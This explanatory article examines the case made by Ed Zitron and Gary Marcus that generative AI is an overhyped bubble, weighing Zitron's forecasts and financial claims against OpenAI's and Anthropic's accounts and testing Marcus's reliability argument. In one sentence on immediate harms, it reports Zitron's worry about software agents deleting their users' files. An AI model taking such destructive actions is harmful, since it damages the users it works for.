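# Ed Zitron, Gary Marcus and the case that generative AI is an overhyped bubble

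## Who the sceptics are and what they claim

Generative AI is software that produces text, code, images or other content after learning patterns from large amounts of data. The best-known kind is the large language model, a neural network trained to predict text. Products such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on these models. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, technology companies have spent enormous sums on the models and the data centres that run them. A loose group of writers and researchers thinks the companies will never earn most of this money back. The two best known are Ed Zitron, a publicist turned newsletter writer who bases his case on company accounts, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who points to the models' technical limits.

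People who call AI a bubble usually mean at least one of these things, and often blur them:

1. AI companies lose money on what they sell.
2. The models have stopped improving, or nobody can trust them enough to rely on their work.
3. The companies that build data centres will not recover what they spend on them.

Each can be true while the others are false, as a company's accounts can show. Training is the computation that creates a model before anyone can buy it, and inference is the computation that runs the model each time someone uses it. Suppose a company takes $10 million from its customers and spends $6 million on inference to serve them. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, is 40%. If it also spends $9 million on research, training, marketing and overheads, it has an operating loss of $5 million. This company loses money overall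 but makes money on each sale, so it could in principle grow out of its loss. A company with a negative gross margin could not, because every new customer would add to the loss.

Building data centres is capital spending, meaning money spent on long-lived assets, and the owner needs years of revenue to earn it back. A bubble here means investment at prices that later earnings cannot justify, whether or not the technology works. The people who finance a product can therefore be ruined even if it is useful. They can also make money for a long time from an unreliable product if customers put up with the errors.

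In November 2025, Jon Bateman, a podcast host at the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, asked Zitron whether someone who believes in the bubble must also believe that the technology is bad. *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble* (Bateman and Zitron, 2025), the resulting interview, distinguishes technical critics such as Marcus from financial critics such as Zitron. But Zitron then made all three claims himself. He doubted that any AI company made a profit even on inference, said that the models had stopped getting better, and estimated that big technology companies would need $2 trillion in extra revenue from AI by 2030.

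Zitron has weakened his case by combining these claims, because his claim about improvement has not held up. By August 2026, in *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) conceded that language models could do more than before and could speed up small units of work. He still denied that anyone should hand a whole job over to them, a claim about trust that is much easier to defend.

### Zitron and Marcus

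Zitron, who is English, began as a video games journalist and founded a public relations firm, EZPR, in 2013. He started his newsletter, *Where's Your Ed At*, as a hobby in 2020 and later added a podcast about the technology industry, *Better Offline*. AI became his main subject after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the staff's devotion to Altman struck Zitron as cult-like. He told Bateman that he looked for the profits behind the enthusiasm and found only losses.

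Zitron has a large audience for a writer outside the established press. According to a *Wired* profile by Tommy Craggs, excerpted in *Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026), his newsletter had more than 80,000 subscribers and his podcast was among Spotify's top 20 technology shows. In August 2026, Zitron said the newsletter had nearly 115,000 subscribers. Paying subscribers get a weekly instalment, usually of 10,000 to 18,000 words. Television and radio producers regularly invite him to explain why he expects the boom to end.

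Longreads (2025) pointed out that Zitron, awkwardly for a critic of the industry, was still a publicist for mostly technology clients, some of them in AI. He has since said that he no longer really does that work and that the paid newsletter and the podcast are now his business. His income has therefore moved from companies that might prefer milder criticism to readers who presumably like his current approach. Both arrangements are reasons to check his figures, though neither makes them wrong.

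Marcus is an emeritus professor at New York University who studied how children acquire language, and he founded a machine-learning company, Geometric Intelligence, which Uber bought in 2016. In August 2023 he published an essay asking what would happen if generative AI turned out to be a dud, given how much investors and governments had already staked on it. Zitron took up the subject three months later, and he credits Marcus with seeing early that ever larger models would bring diminishing returns. Marcus doubts that generative AI will repay its cost because, in his view, it makes too many unpredictable errors.

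### The Rot Economy

Zitron's case rests on a theory of the technology industry that he worked out before he wrote much about AI. He calls it the Rot Economy, and it has four steps.

In *The Rot Economy*, a 2023 essay, Zitron argued that investors reward growth in revenue, market share or valuation, and care little whether a company is well run or makes anything good. One of his examples was Meta, the owner of Facebook. Its shares rose by double digits after Mark Zuckerberg laid off 11,000 people and promised a "year of efficiency", even though the division building the metaverse, his virtual-reality world, had just lost $13.7 billion. Another example was Uber, which Zitron said might never turn a profit. But Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023, and Zitron has since acknowledged that the company had a path to profitability.

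Zitron next argues that the biggest tech companies are running out of growth. In *Tech's biggest businesses have stopped growing. AI can't solve that for them* (June 2024), he noted that only 100 million people had come online between 2022 and 2023, the slowest growth in 18 years. He also cited estimates from the web-traffic firm Similarweb that visits had fallen since 2021 by 27.7% for Facebook and 11.6% for Amazon. He acknowledged that these figures exclude apps, which is a serious gap for companies whose customers mostly use phones. In *The Rot-Com Bubble* (2024), he lists the markets that should have replaced the old ones but disappointed: digital collectibles known as NFTs, cryptocurrency and the metaverse.

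Companies short of new customers then squeeze the ones they have. For *Never Forgive Them*, an essay from late 2024, Zitron bought Amazon's bestselling laptop, a $238 Acer, and timed the setup, which took more than 50 minutes including updates. Windows required him to open a Microsoft account, showed him an advertisement for Microsoft's cloud storage and turned on personalised advertising by default. He argues that laptop sales had been falling for over a decade, so the manufacturers and Microsoft needed another way to make money from each machine.

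Finally, executives present AI as the next great source of growth. Generative AI suits this purpose, Zitron wrote, because it has "the hint of utility, the scent of a product", so investors can imagine it becoming another cloud-computing business. This step ties the Rot Economy to the bubble. If companies are buying chips because they need a growth story, the scale of their buying is weak evidence that customers want what the chips produce.

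The theory resembles "enshittification", the writer Cory Doctorow's term for a three-stage decline in which platforms first treat their users well, then exploit them to benefit business customers, and finally exploit the business customers too. Zitron thinks this account assumes too much strategy on the companies' part. He blames the demand for growth itself, so his theory also covers firms such as Microsoft and Salesforce that have no clear divide between users and business customers.

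### How the theory and the forecasts have fared

In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that none of the big technology firms really knew how to grow any more, naming Google and Microsoft. Dan Luu, a software engineer and blogger, compared those remarks with the companies' results in a 2026 review, *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. The percentages show year-on-year growth, and profit means operating profit.

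| | 2024 | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, revenue | $165bn (+22%) | $201bn (+22%) | $117bn (+30%) |
| Meta, profit | $69bn (+48%) | $83bn (+20%) | $42bn (+10%) |
| Alphabet (Google), revenue | $350bn (+14%) | $403bn (+15%) | $230bn (+23%) |
| Alphabet (Google), profit | $112bn (+33%) | $129bn (+15%) | $80bn (+30%) |
| Microsoft, revenue | $262bn (+15%) | $305bn (+17%) | $173bn (+18%) |
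| Microsoft, profit | $118bn (+17%) | $143bn (+21%) | $79bn (+19%) |

A defender of Zitron might answer that the AI boom is feeding these numbers, since Microsoft and Google rent computers to AI companies. There is something in this. Zitron told Bateman that OpenAI had spent about $8.6 billion on inference at Microsoft's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. But Microsoft's revenue rose by $43 billion that year, five times as much, and OpenAI was already a customer the year before. Meta is the cleaner test, because it lives on advertising and not on renting out computers, and its revenue grew fastest of all. The claim that these firms had run out of growth is simply wrong. (Meta's profit did grow far more slowly than its revenue in early 2026, so its costs were climbing quickly. That bears on whether its spending will pay, which is a separate matter.)

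The review gives more support to the claim that the pursuit of growth makes products worse. Luu worked at Google in 2013 and recalls asking a search engineer about advertisements that were starting to look like search results. An earlier study had found that users confused the two more when they looked more alike. The engineer predicted that Google would make the change in many small steps over several years, because each step would earn a lot of money and be too small for objectors to stop. Luu says this happened and that Google search now has serious quality problems.

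But the anecdote also weakens Zitron's sequence of events, because Google was nowhere near the end of its growth in 2013. If a company degrades its product while business is booming, a slowdown isn't needed to explain the degradation. And if degrading the product brings in more money, as Luu points out, the company has another way to grow and less reason to turn to AI in desperation. The first and third steps of the theory, on investors' appetites and how these affect products, still stand, but the account of why companies turned to AI loses most of its support.

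Luu then scored a longer list of forecasts and concluded that Zitron was "wrong on the predictions and also wrong on the reasoning". Zitron said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini chatbot was so unrealistic that the chief executive should lose his job over it, but Gemini ended the year with 750 million. In passages that Tsai quotes, Zitron also expected a fire sale of Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, and thought even $10 billion implausible. Cursor found a buyer in 2026 at $60 billion. He expected the bubble to pop no later than the second quarter of 2026, but the quarter passed without a crash.

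Luu's list is not a random sample, and the review is openly contemptuous of its subject. ChatGPT proposed the predictions, with no instruction to favour hits or misses, and Luu then read or skimmed the posts and discarded any prediction that was untestable or trivially true. One discarded prediction was that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Zitron was right, because OpenAI raised the money, but Luu thought a company with costs above its revenue had few other options. Discarding such predictions is reasonable, though it lowers the number of hits. Still, someone who calls a target so absurd that an executive should be fired over it should almost never be wrong, so one such miss is enough to show overconfidence.

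Zitron's dated misses run up to November 2025. Most of his predictions since then either have no date or have a deadline that hasn't passed, so his more recent record is hard to judge. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, the blogger Nick Heer concludes, rightly it seems, that the press should turn more often to financial experts and more careful journalists, who have raised many of the same worries about spending and valuations. Zitron's poor forecasting is a reason to give his claims less weight, but it does little to settle whether the data centres will be profitable, and Luu professes almost no interest in that question.

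### Danger and regulation

The sceptics share a dislike of hype, but they disagree much more than this suggests about whether AI is dangerous and what governments should do about it.

Zitron disputes the premise of the extinction warnings. They usually concern artificial general intelligence, a system with human-like powers of thought, which Zitron called "simply not possible based on how generative AI works". He said this in 2024, when he was also insisting that the models had stopped improving, and the claim deserves less confidence than he gave it. He worries about more immediate harms, including people taking medical or tax advice from a chatbot, software agents deleting their users' files, pollution from the gas turbines that power data centres, and small investors buying Nvidia shares at their peak. He complains that the industry lacks effective regulation, but his main remedy is for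 technology companies to give up their addiction to growth.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist, go further and treat the warnings as part of the sales pitch. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) argues that "AI" is a marketing label for a jumble of technologies, and that those who predict doom and those who predict abundance share a belief in the machines' enormous power, which suits the companies selling them. Bender and Hanna would rather lawmakers dealt with present harms to workers, artists and people hurt by automated decisions. The disagreement does not follow the usual political lines. In a May 2026 episode of their podcast, Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they played a clip of Senator Bernie Sanders warning that humanity could lose control of AI. When Sanders said it was not just Bernie Sanders talking, Bender said, "Oh, but it's so terrible that it is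 Bernie Sanders talking."

Marcus takes the risks more seriously than either, but rejects the most extreme forecasts. In September 2026 a former Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, told the CNN presenter Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, replied that nobody need worry about that scenario, and that a constant focus on "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" had made the real risks worse. But he defended Coxon against people trying to smear him, and said that some of Coxon's claims were true and some speculative.

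A low opinion of the models can be a reason to want stricter rules, because a system that makes unpredictable errors does more damage the more widely people use it. Marcus has been asking for such rules since the boom began. In March 2023 he signed the open letter that called on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later he testified to a US Senate subcommittee alongside Altman and proposed a safety review before any wide release, similar to drug approval, and an agency that could monitor products afterwards and recall them. His book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024) also calls for legal liability for harm caused by AI products, disclosure of training data, and payment for the people whose work was used in training.

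## Ed Zitron's case that AI companies cannot make money

Zitron built his financial argument over eighteen months, mostly in four long newsletter posts. He began with demand, going through companies' calls with investors for *Have We Reached Peak AI?* (March 2024) and finding executives who admitted that AI had added nothing to their revenue. The journalist Kelsey Piper, now one of his sharpest critics, grants in The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* that his case was plausible at the time. The models had to get much better before they could recoup their costs, and nobody knew whether they would.

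In *How Does OpenAI Survive?* (July 2024), Zitron argued that OpenAI spent so much more than it earned that it would have to keep raising record sums or find a breakthrough that made its models far cheaper to run. *The Subprime AI Crisis* (September 2024) described how the trouble could spread to software companies. Before 2008, American lenders sold mortgages with low introductory rates, and many borrowers could afford their houses only until the rates went up. Zitron thought software companies were in a similar position because they were building products on models that OpenAI and its rivals sold below cost.

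By September 2025, in *The Case Against Generative AI*, he was applying this argument to the whole industry. He argued that the model companies lose money on what they sell, that the firms building on their models lose money even at the subsidised price, and that an unsubsidised price would drive customers away. Garrison Lovely, a journalist with a book on the AI industry, collects several of the key passages in Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case*. In one, from September 2025, Zitron wrote that the cost of computing for the average user "vastly exceeds" what the company makes from that user.

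Everything else in the argument depends on that claim. The imaginary company with $10 million of revenue, a gross margin of 40% and $9 million of other costs loses $5 million a year. If it triples its sales and holds the other costs steady, it makes $3 million. With a gross margin of minus 40%, the same company would lose $13 million, and tripling its sales would raise the loss to $21 million. Zitron was describing the second case. If OpenAI is in the first, growth helps it, though it may still fail.

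### OpenAI's leaked accounts

In June 2026 a source gave Zitron OpenAI's audited accounts, and the *Financial Times* verified them. The table uses the figures Zitron published in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. The gross profit and margin are calculated from those figures.

| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
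| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Gross margin | 28% | 43% |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Zitron led instead with OpenAI's net loss of $38.5 billion, much of which has little to do with running the business. OpenAI became a for-profit company in 2025, and some investors held rights that could convert into shares. When such rights gain value, accounting rules require the company to record the gain as a loss, although it pays out no cash. This and a similar item added $41.55 billion to the loss. After interest and other small items, the total loss was $60.35 billion, of which OpenAI assigned $21.8 billion to outside holders of stakes in the group, leaving $38.5 billion. The operating loss is a better guide to the business, and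 it grew about 2.4 times in 2025, while the net loss grew nearly eightfold.

OpenAI's gross margin was positive in both years, and it improved. This is very hard to reconcile with Zitron's claim on a podcast in November 2025 that OpenAI's cost of doing business was "two or three times what they are making in revenue". He added, "And that's just the inference. That's before training." He was right about total costs, which were 2.6 times revenue in 2025, but that total includes training. Even everything Microsoft charged OpenAI that year, including for research, came to $17.2 billion, or 1.3 times revenue.

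The accounts also cast doubt on a figure Zitron gave Bateman, that OpenAI had spent about $8.6 billion on inference at Microsoft in nine months. For the full year, OpenAI booked only $6.05 billion of Microsoft's charges as cost of revenue and $0.53 billion as marketing. Both sets of figures can be right if OpenAI also runs a lot of inference for research, such as testing models or generating training data. In that case, the $8.6 billion would include more than the cost of serving customers.

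A defender of Zitron could ask whether the 43% margin counts the cost of serving free users. In February 2026 ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and only 50 million paying subscribers. Lovely takes the cost of revenue to include free users' computing, but the published figures don't show whether it does. If OpenAI books that computing under sales and marketing, the margin makes the business look more profitable than it is.

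In the worst case, where the entire marketing budget went on free users, serving everyone would cost $13.23 billion, almost exactly OpenAI's revenue. The company would then roughly break even before research and overheads, with costs far below two or three times revenue. This case is unlikely because so little of Microsoft's bill fell under marketing, though other cloud suppliers may have served some of the free users.

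The marketing budget does support a different objection, which one of Lovely's readers raised. A business has to pay to win customers as well as to serve them. In both years OpenAI spent slightly more on sales and marketing than it made in gross profit, which left nothing to pay for research. That shortfall is temporary if OpenAI can keep its customers without spending as much again. Otherwise, the 43% margin matters much less than Lovely suggests.

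### Does training belong in the margin?

Lovely argues that Zitron spent years insisting that these companies lose money on their customers, and that Zitron's own scoop disproved it. Lovely doesn't claim that OpenAI is profitable or that its business model is sound. He notes that OpenAI expects to lose $115 billion before it turns a profit, nearly four times the previous record, Uber's $31.5 billion.

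According to Lovely, Zitron responded that training costs should count towards the gross margin. This fails as a defence of the original claim, because a new subscriber adds to the inference bill but does not require OpenAI to train another model. Training therefore cannot make each extra customer unprofitable.

The argument does have some merit as a point about the business, though. An AI company can't train one good model and sell it for ten years. Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*, points out that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. If customers abandon a model within months, training is more like a regular running cost than the cost of building a factory, and a profit estimate that leaves it out will be too high.

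The research group Epoch AI tried to estimate whether OpenAI earned enough from GPT-5 over the model's life to cover the cost of developing it. According to Piper, Epoch found that OpenAI made money serving GPT-5 but had not recovered the development cost by the time the next generation replaced it. That is a serious problem for investors. Piper thinks Zitron could have made good use of the finding, but he would first have had to accept that serving the model was profitable.

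The accounts suggest that the gap between OpenAI's gross profit and its research spending is closing in relative terms. Gross profit covered 13% of research spending in 2024 and 29% in 2025. But the dollar gap, which investors have to fund, doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Zitron wrote in May 2026 that he couldn't wait for OpenAI and Anthropic to file their prospectuses. Anthropic filed first. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated October 26, and an amendment a week later added third-quarter figures.

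In the first quarter of 2025 Anthropic took in $376 million, or about 40 cents for each dollar it spent on computing. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in $2.08 per dollar, as Lorica notes. The spending includes training as well as inference, so these figures don't prove that Anthropic lost money on its customers in early 2025. It did so only if more than about 40% of the computing spending went on serving them. Still, Zitron was broadly right that Anthropic's computing bill far exceeded its sales in that period.

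Zitron forecast that costs would keep rising in step with revenue. Parekh (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, more on "Mo' Money & Mo' Problems"*, reports that revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times as high as in the same quarter a year earlier, while computing costs were four times as high.

The table shows what happened during 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the third-quarter results, and *Anthropic更新招股书* (Lü Qian, 2026), a Chinese news report on the amended filing, gives the computing bill for that quarter. The first-quarter figures are the first-half totals minus the second-quarter figures.

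| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per $1 of compute | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | $1.40 | –$1.67bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | $2.08 | +$0.97bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | $1.72 | –$0.57bn |

In May the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Anthropic expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion and its first operating profit, $559 million. In *Anthropic's "Profitability" Swindle*, Zitron replied that the profit was an accounting effect. Anthropic had just agreed to rent computers from Elon Musk's company SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month, with a reduced fee in May and June. He argued that the discount produced the profit, that costs would rise from July, and that the underlying business had not changed.

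How much of this was right depends partly on the size of the discount, which SpaceX did not disclose. The full fee for the two months would have been $2.5 billion, so a discount of about 39% or more would account for the whole $974 million profit, and a discount that large is quite possible. If SpaceX charged nothing for those months, adding the full fee to compute costs would cut revenue per dollar of compute to about $1.43, barely better than in the first quarter. But that is still more than three times the figure for early 2025, so the claim that costs rise in step with revenue fails even under the assumption most favorable to it.

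He was right that the profit would not last. Anthropic blamed the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Without the donation charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The computing bill is more worrying because it rose 78% from the previous quarter, while revenue rose 47%. Revenue growth had also slowed, from 144% in the second quarter. Whether margins recover depends a good deal on how soon cheaper capacity replaces the short-term rentals.

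Zitron also doubted Anthropic's reported revenue. In March 2026 the company's finance chief, Krishna Rao, had declared under oath that its revenue to date exceeded $5 billion. Zitron could not reconcile this with reports of $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026 alone. Rao was presumably counting only completed years, since the prospectus lists revenue of $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, which adds up to just over $5 billion. Second-quarter revenue and profit both exceeded the leaked forecasts.

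Some of Anthropic's supporters overstate things in the other direction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that Anthropic "is profitable" and points to $3.9 billion of positive cash flow in the first half. That shows the company was not burning cash on its operations. But it had an operating loss of $693 million in the same six months and $1.26 billion over the first nine. Close to break-even is a fairer description. (The $80.7 billion net loss in the first half is no more informative than OpenAI's $38.5 billion, since $72.4 billion of it came from revaluing notes that convert into shares.)

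### What an 85% margin means

After the filing, a more flattering figure for Anthropic began to circulate, a margin of 85%. It appears in the headline of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, a newsletter from the technology news site The Information. Xu Chao reports in *SemiAnalysis解读Anthropic招股书* that the research firm SemiAnalysis gives the same figure for what it calls inference gross margin, and 41% for compute margin. Xu warns that neither number can be substituted for the other or for the company's overall profit margin.

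The 85% appears to be the share of revenue left after paying only for the computing that serves customers. The prospectus is consistent with this. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company estimates less than a third of this went on serving customers. That is at most 18% of revenue, which leaves at least 82%. The 85% figure excludes training, salaries and marketing, so it cannot show that Anthropic makes money overall.

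The split between serving and research is also Anthropic's own estimate, and a company about to sell shares has an incentive to make the serving share look small. But all of Anthropic's computing, including training, cost 55% of revenue in the first half of 2026 and 58% in the third quarter. Revenue would therefore have comfortably covered the cost of serving customers even if all of that computing had been used for it.

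### Where the subsidies are

The subprime argument is stronger for subscriptions. Subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, while developers who use a model through the API, which lets other software call it, pay for what they use. In July 2026 SemiAnalysis estimated that a $200 monthly plan could buy $8,000 to $12,000 of usage at API prices, and that a plan lost money once the average subscriber used 5% to 10% of the allowance. Xu adds in *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* that the labs were pushing customers towards the API, where gross margins exceeded 85%. Parekh (2026) writes in *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Subscription Value Gap* that by October both OpenAI and Anthropic were trimming the subsidies.

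Zitron found users of OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, who used $1,000 to $2,000 of computing in a week on a $200 monthly plan. He took this as proof that the subscriptions were "deeply unprofitable". Piper replies that an all-you-can-eat restaurant also loses money on its hungriest customers. The comparison is partly fair, but most diners fill up quickly, while software agents can work all night, so revenue from light users may not always cover the losses on heavy ones. OpenAI's audited accounts do show that such losses did not overwhelm its business in 2025.

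The last step in Zitron's argument is that higher prices drive customers away. Rippling, a maker of personnel software, did respond to prices. In May 2026 Anthropic's models did 57% of the coding work of hundreds of Rippling's engineers, and OpenAI's did 16%. The Information's *Anthropic's Margin is OpenAI's Opportunity* reports that the positions have since reversed, as OpenAI undercut Anthropic. But the engineers switched suppliers and kept using AI, whereas Zitron expected customers to give it up. Anthropic's high margins invite cheaper competitors, which threaten those margins.

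His argument also did not allow for falling costs. Piper estimates that a model as capable as GPT-4 costs about a thousandth as much to use as GPT-4 did at its release. A company can therefore cut its price for a given task and still widen its margin. Many customers spend the savings on newer models that need more computing, which is one reason the total computing bill keeps growing.

### From economics to fraud

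In spring 2026, Piper complained more broadly that Zitron had changed his argument without admitting it. In 2024 he said that businesses weren't using AI and that the models weren't improving. Once businesses were paying and the models had improved, she writes, he shifted towards alleging that the companies were lying. After OpenAI announced revenue of $2 billion a month, Zitron compared the company to FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in a fraud. He said he would bet that OpenAI was counting free usage as revenue, but admitted he had no proof.

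Private companies do sometimes inflate their numbers, and Zitron was right to want audited ones. But his suspicions made his case very hard to test, since he could dismiss any favorable figure as a lie. The audited accounts later fitted OpenAI's public claims. The company had claimed revenue of $1 billion a quarter by the end of 2024, and the accounts show $3.7 billion for that year. Zitron published those accounts as reliable, and they contain no sign of the scheme he had bet on.

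Zitron argues that the companies are building far too many data centres, and that many of the promised ones are not being built. Piper also points out that the second claim, if true, weakens the first.

### The share sale and OpenAI's growth

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. Early that month, according to Lü, some current and prospective investors were considering a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, down from an earlier expectation of about $2 trillion. Even the lower figure is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue.

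In one version of Zitron's forecast, the labs run out of cash. The sale makes that much less likely for Anthropic in the near future. Anthropic already held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, although it has promised to spend several times that on computing. A high valuation can't refute the claim that AI is a bubble, because the claim is that such valuations are too high.

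*Fortune* reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was said to be stagnating. Revenue may still be growing, but OpenAI needs much more of it. At its 2025 gross margin, it would have needed about $62 billion of revenue to cover that year's research, marketing and overheads, nearly five times what it took in. The $2 billion a month it announced in March 2026 comes to $24 billion a year. Investors also seem to have become more cautious. Lü reports market talk that OpenAI had cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion.

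## Gary Marcus's case that language models are too unreliable to repay their cost

Marcus derives a forecast about money from a claim about how language models work. Written out, his argument has five steps:

1. Language models learn statistical patterns from their training data.
2. They make mistakes that are hard to predict, especially on cases unlike that data.
3. Scaling, which means improving models by increasing their size, data and computation, does not cure this.
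4. Customers will pay only so much for tools they cannot rely on.
5. The investment in generative AI will therefore disappoint.

Marcus blames language models' errors on their lack of a world model, an internal picture of how things are that a system can consult and update. He argues that models without one can't be reliable, and that "without reliability, profits are limited".

### Where the argument came from

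Marcus found the problem in much smaller networks in the 1990s. He trained one to copy binary numbers but showed it only even numbers, which end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it changed the final 1 to a 0. The network had learned a pattern that fitted every example but had missed the rule "copy the input". Marcus told Leah Hoffmann in an interview for *Communications of the ACM* that neural networks, as people usually use them, are function approximators. They fit a curve to examples, and the fit can be poor where there are no examples.

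Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) listed ten weaknesses of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks that underlies today's language models. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he argued that the predictable improvement of models as they grew was only a trend and might stop. His 2025 account of the dispute in Fortune quotes Sam Altman's response: "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic." ChatGPT appeared eight months after the essay and GPT-4 a year after it, so progress did not stop as soon as the title suggested.

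Marcus's alternative is neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules and symbols. One example is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry problems. Its language model suggests points or lines to add to a diagram, and a conventional program applies the rules of geometry to look for a proof. The program makes no logical errors, and with the model's suggestions it doesn't have to try every possible construction.

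### The Tower of Hanoi

Researchers at Apple ran the best-known test of the second and third steps. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty could be raised gradually. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 moves for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to list every move. The procedure is the same at every size, so a system that has learned it should be able to solve larger puzzles by applying it for more moves.

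According to Apple's summary, ordinary models did better on the easiest puzzles and reasoning models on those of medium difficulty, but both failed completely on the hardest. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. As Dubach points out in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, giving them the solution procedure did not help, and they wrote less as they neared the point of complete failure, even though they had room to write more.

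*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that the test confused a model's ability to reason with its ability to write out a long answer. Models can produce only a limited number of tokens, or word fragments, and a full list of moves soon exceeds the limit. In a preliminary test, the same kinds of model were nearly always right when they wrote a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Another of Apple's puzzles, River Crossing, included cases that have no solution, as *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also found, and failing those shouldn't count against a model.

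But the token limit does not explain the Hanoi failures. Shojaee and colleagues replied that the eight-disk solution fits easily within the limit, and that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the puzzle with a budget of 30,000 tokens, and no answer reached that limit. Marcus made the same point about eight disks in a post answering seven objections to the paper by Shojaee and colleagues. He added that a model that solves the puzzle by writing a program is getting help from symbolic AI, so its success supports his position.

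Compounding errors may explain part of the collapse. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would solve the puzzle 28% of the time with seven disks, 8% of the time with eight and almost never with ten. The score can therefore collapse suddenly without a sudden loss of reasoning. Small, steady error rates like this would also put the first mistake within the first hundred moves or so, roughly where Apple found it, but they wouldn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles.

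This reading credits the models with more intelligence, but it still supports Marcus's worry about long jobs, where one mistake can ruin the result. The effect on customers depends on whether the model can use tools, since a customer who wants the puzzle solved will be happy with a program that solves it. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Marcus's *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, thought the study resembled earlier trick questions that expose language models' failings. He cared more about whether the models had useful applications.

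### Who gets credit for the gains

Marcus now attributes much of the recent progress to hybrids of neural networks and symbolic rules. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), he applied that description to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Leaked source code had revealed a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, made up largely of if-then rules. Marcus concluded that Claude Code was better because of this neurosymbolic design, not because of scaling, and called this a massive vindication.

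Nearly all software contains if-then rules, so finding them around a model in the leak doesn't show how much of the improvement they caused. Someone would have to run older and newer models inside the same program to find out, and Marcus cites no such test. The definition of neurosymbolic is also broad. If it includes every model that calls a program, it includes most of the products that investors are paying for, and the weakness of pure language models matters much less to those investors.

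A month later, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus shared comments from the computer scientist Cal Newport, who found it most notable that the model had done this with written-out reasoning, without the elaborate scaffolding of earlier systems. That fits poorly with the hybrid explanation. Newport also guessed that the model was extremely expensive to run. But Willison (2026) reports in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that by August OpenAI was spending less than $2,000 on each of ten results on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade.

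On October 6, OpenAI released solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that OpenAI had disclosed neither the method nor the failure rate. He wrote that the system could be a step towards general intelligence or a clever use of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Mowshowitz partly answered him in *New Math from OpenAI*, reporting that OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. The success rate was therefore about 9%. That rate would be poor for an accountant, but it is extraordinary for open problems because mathematicians can discard the failures.

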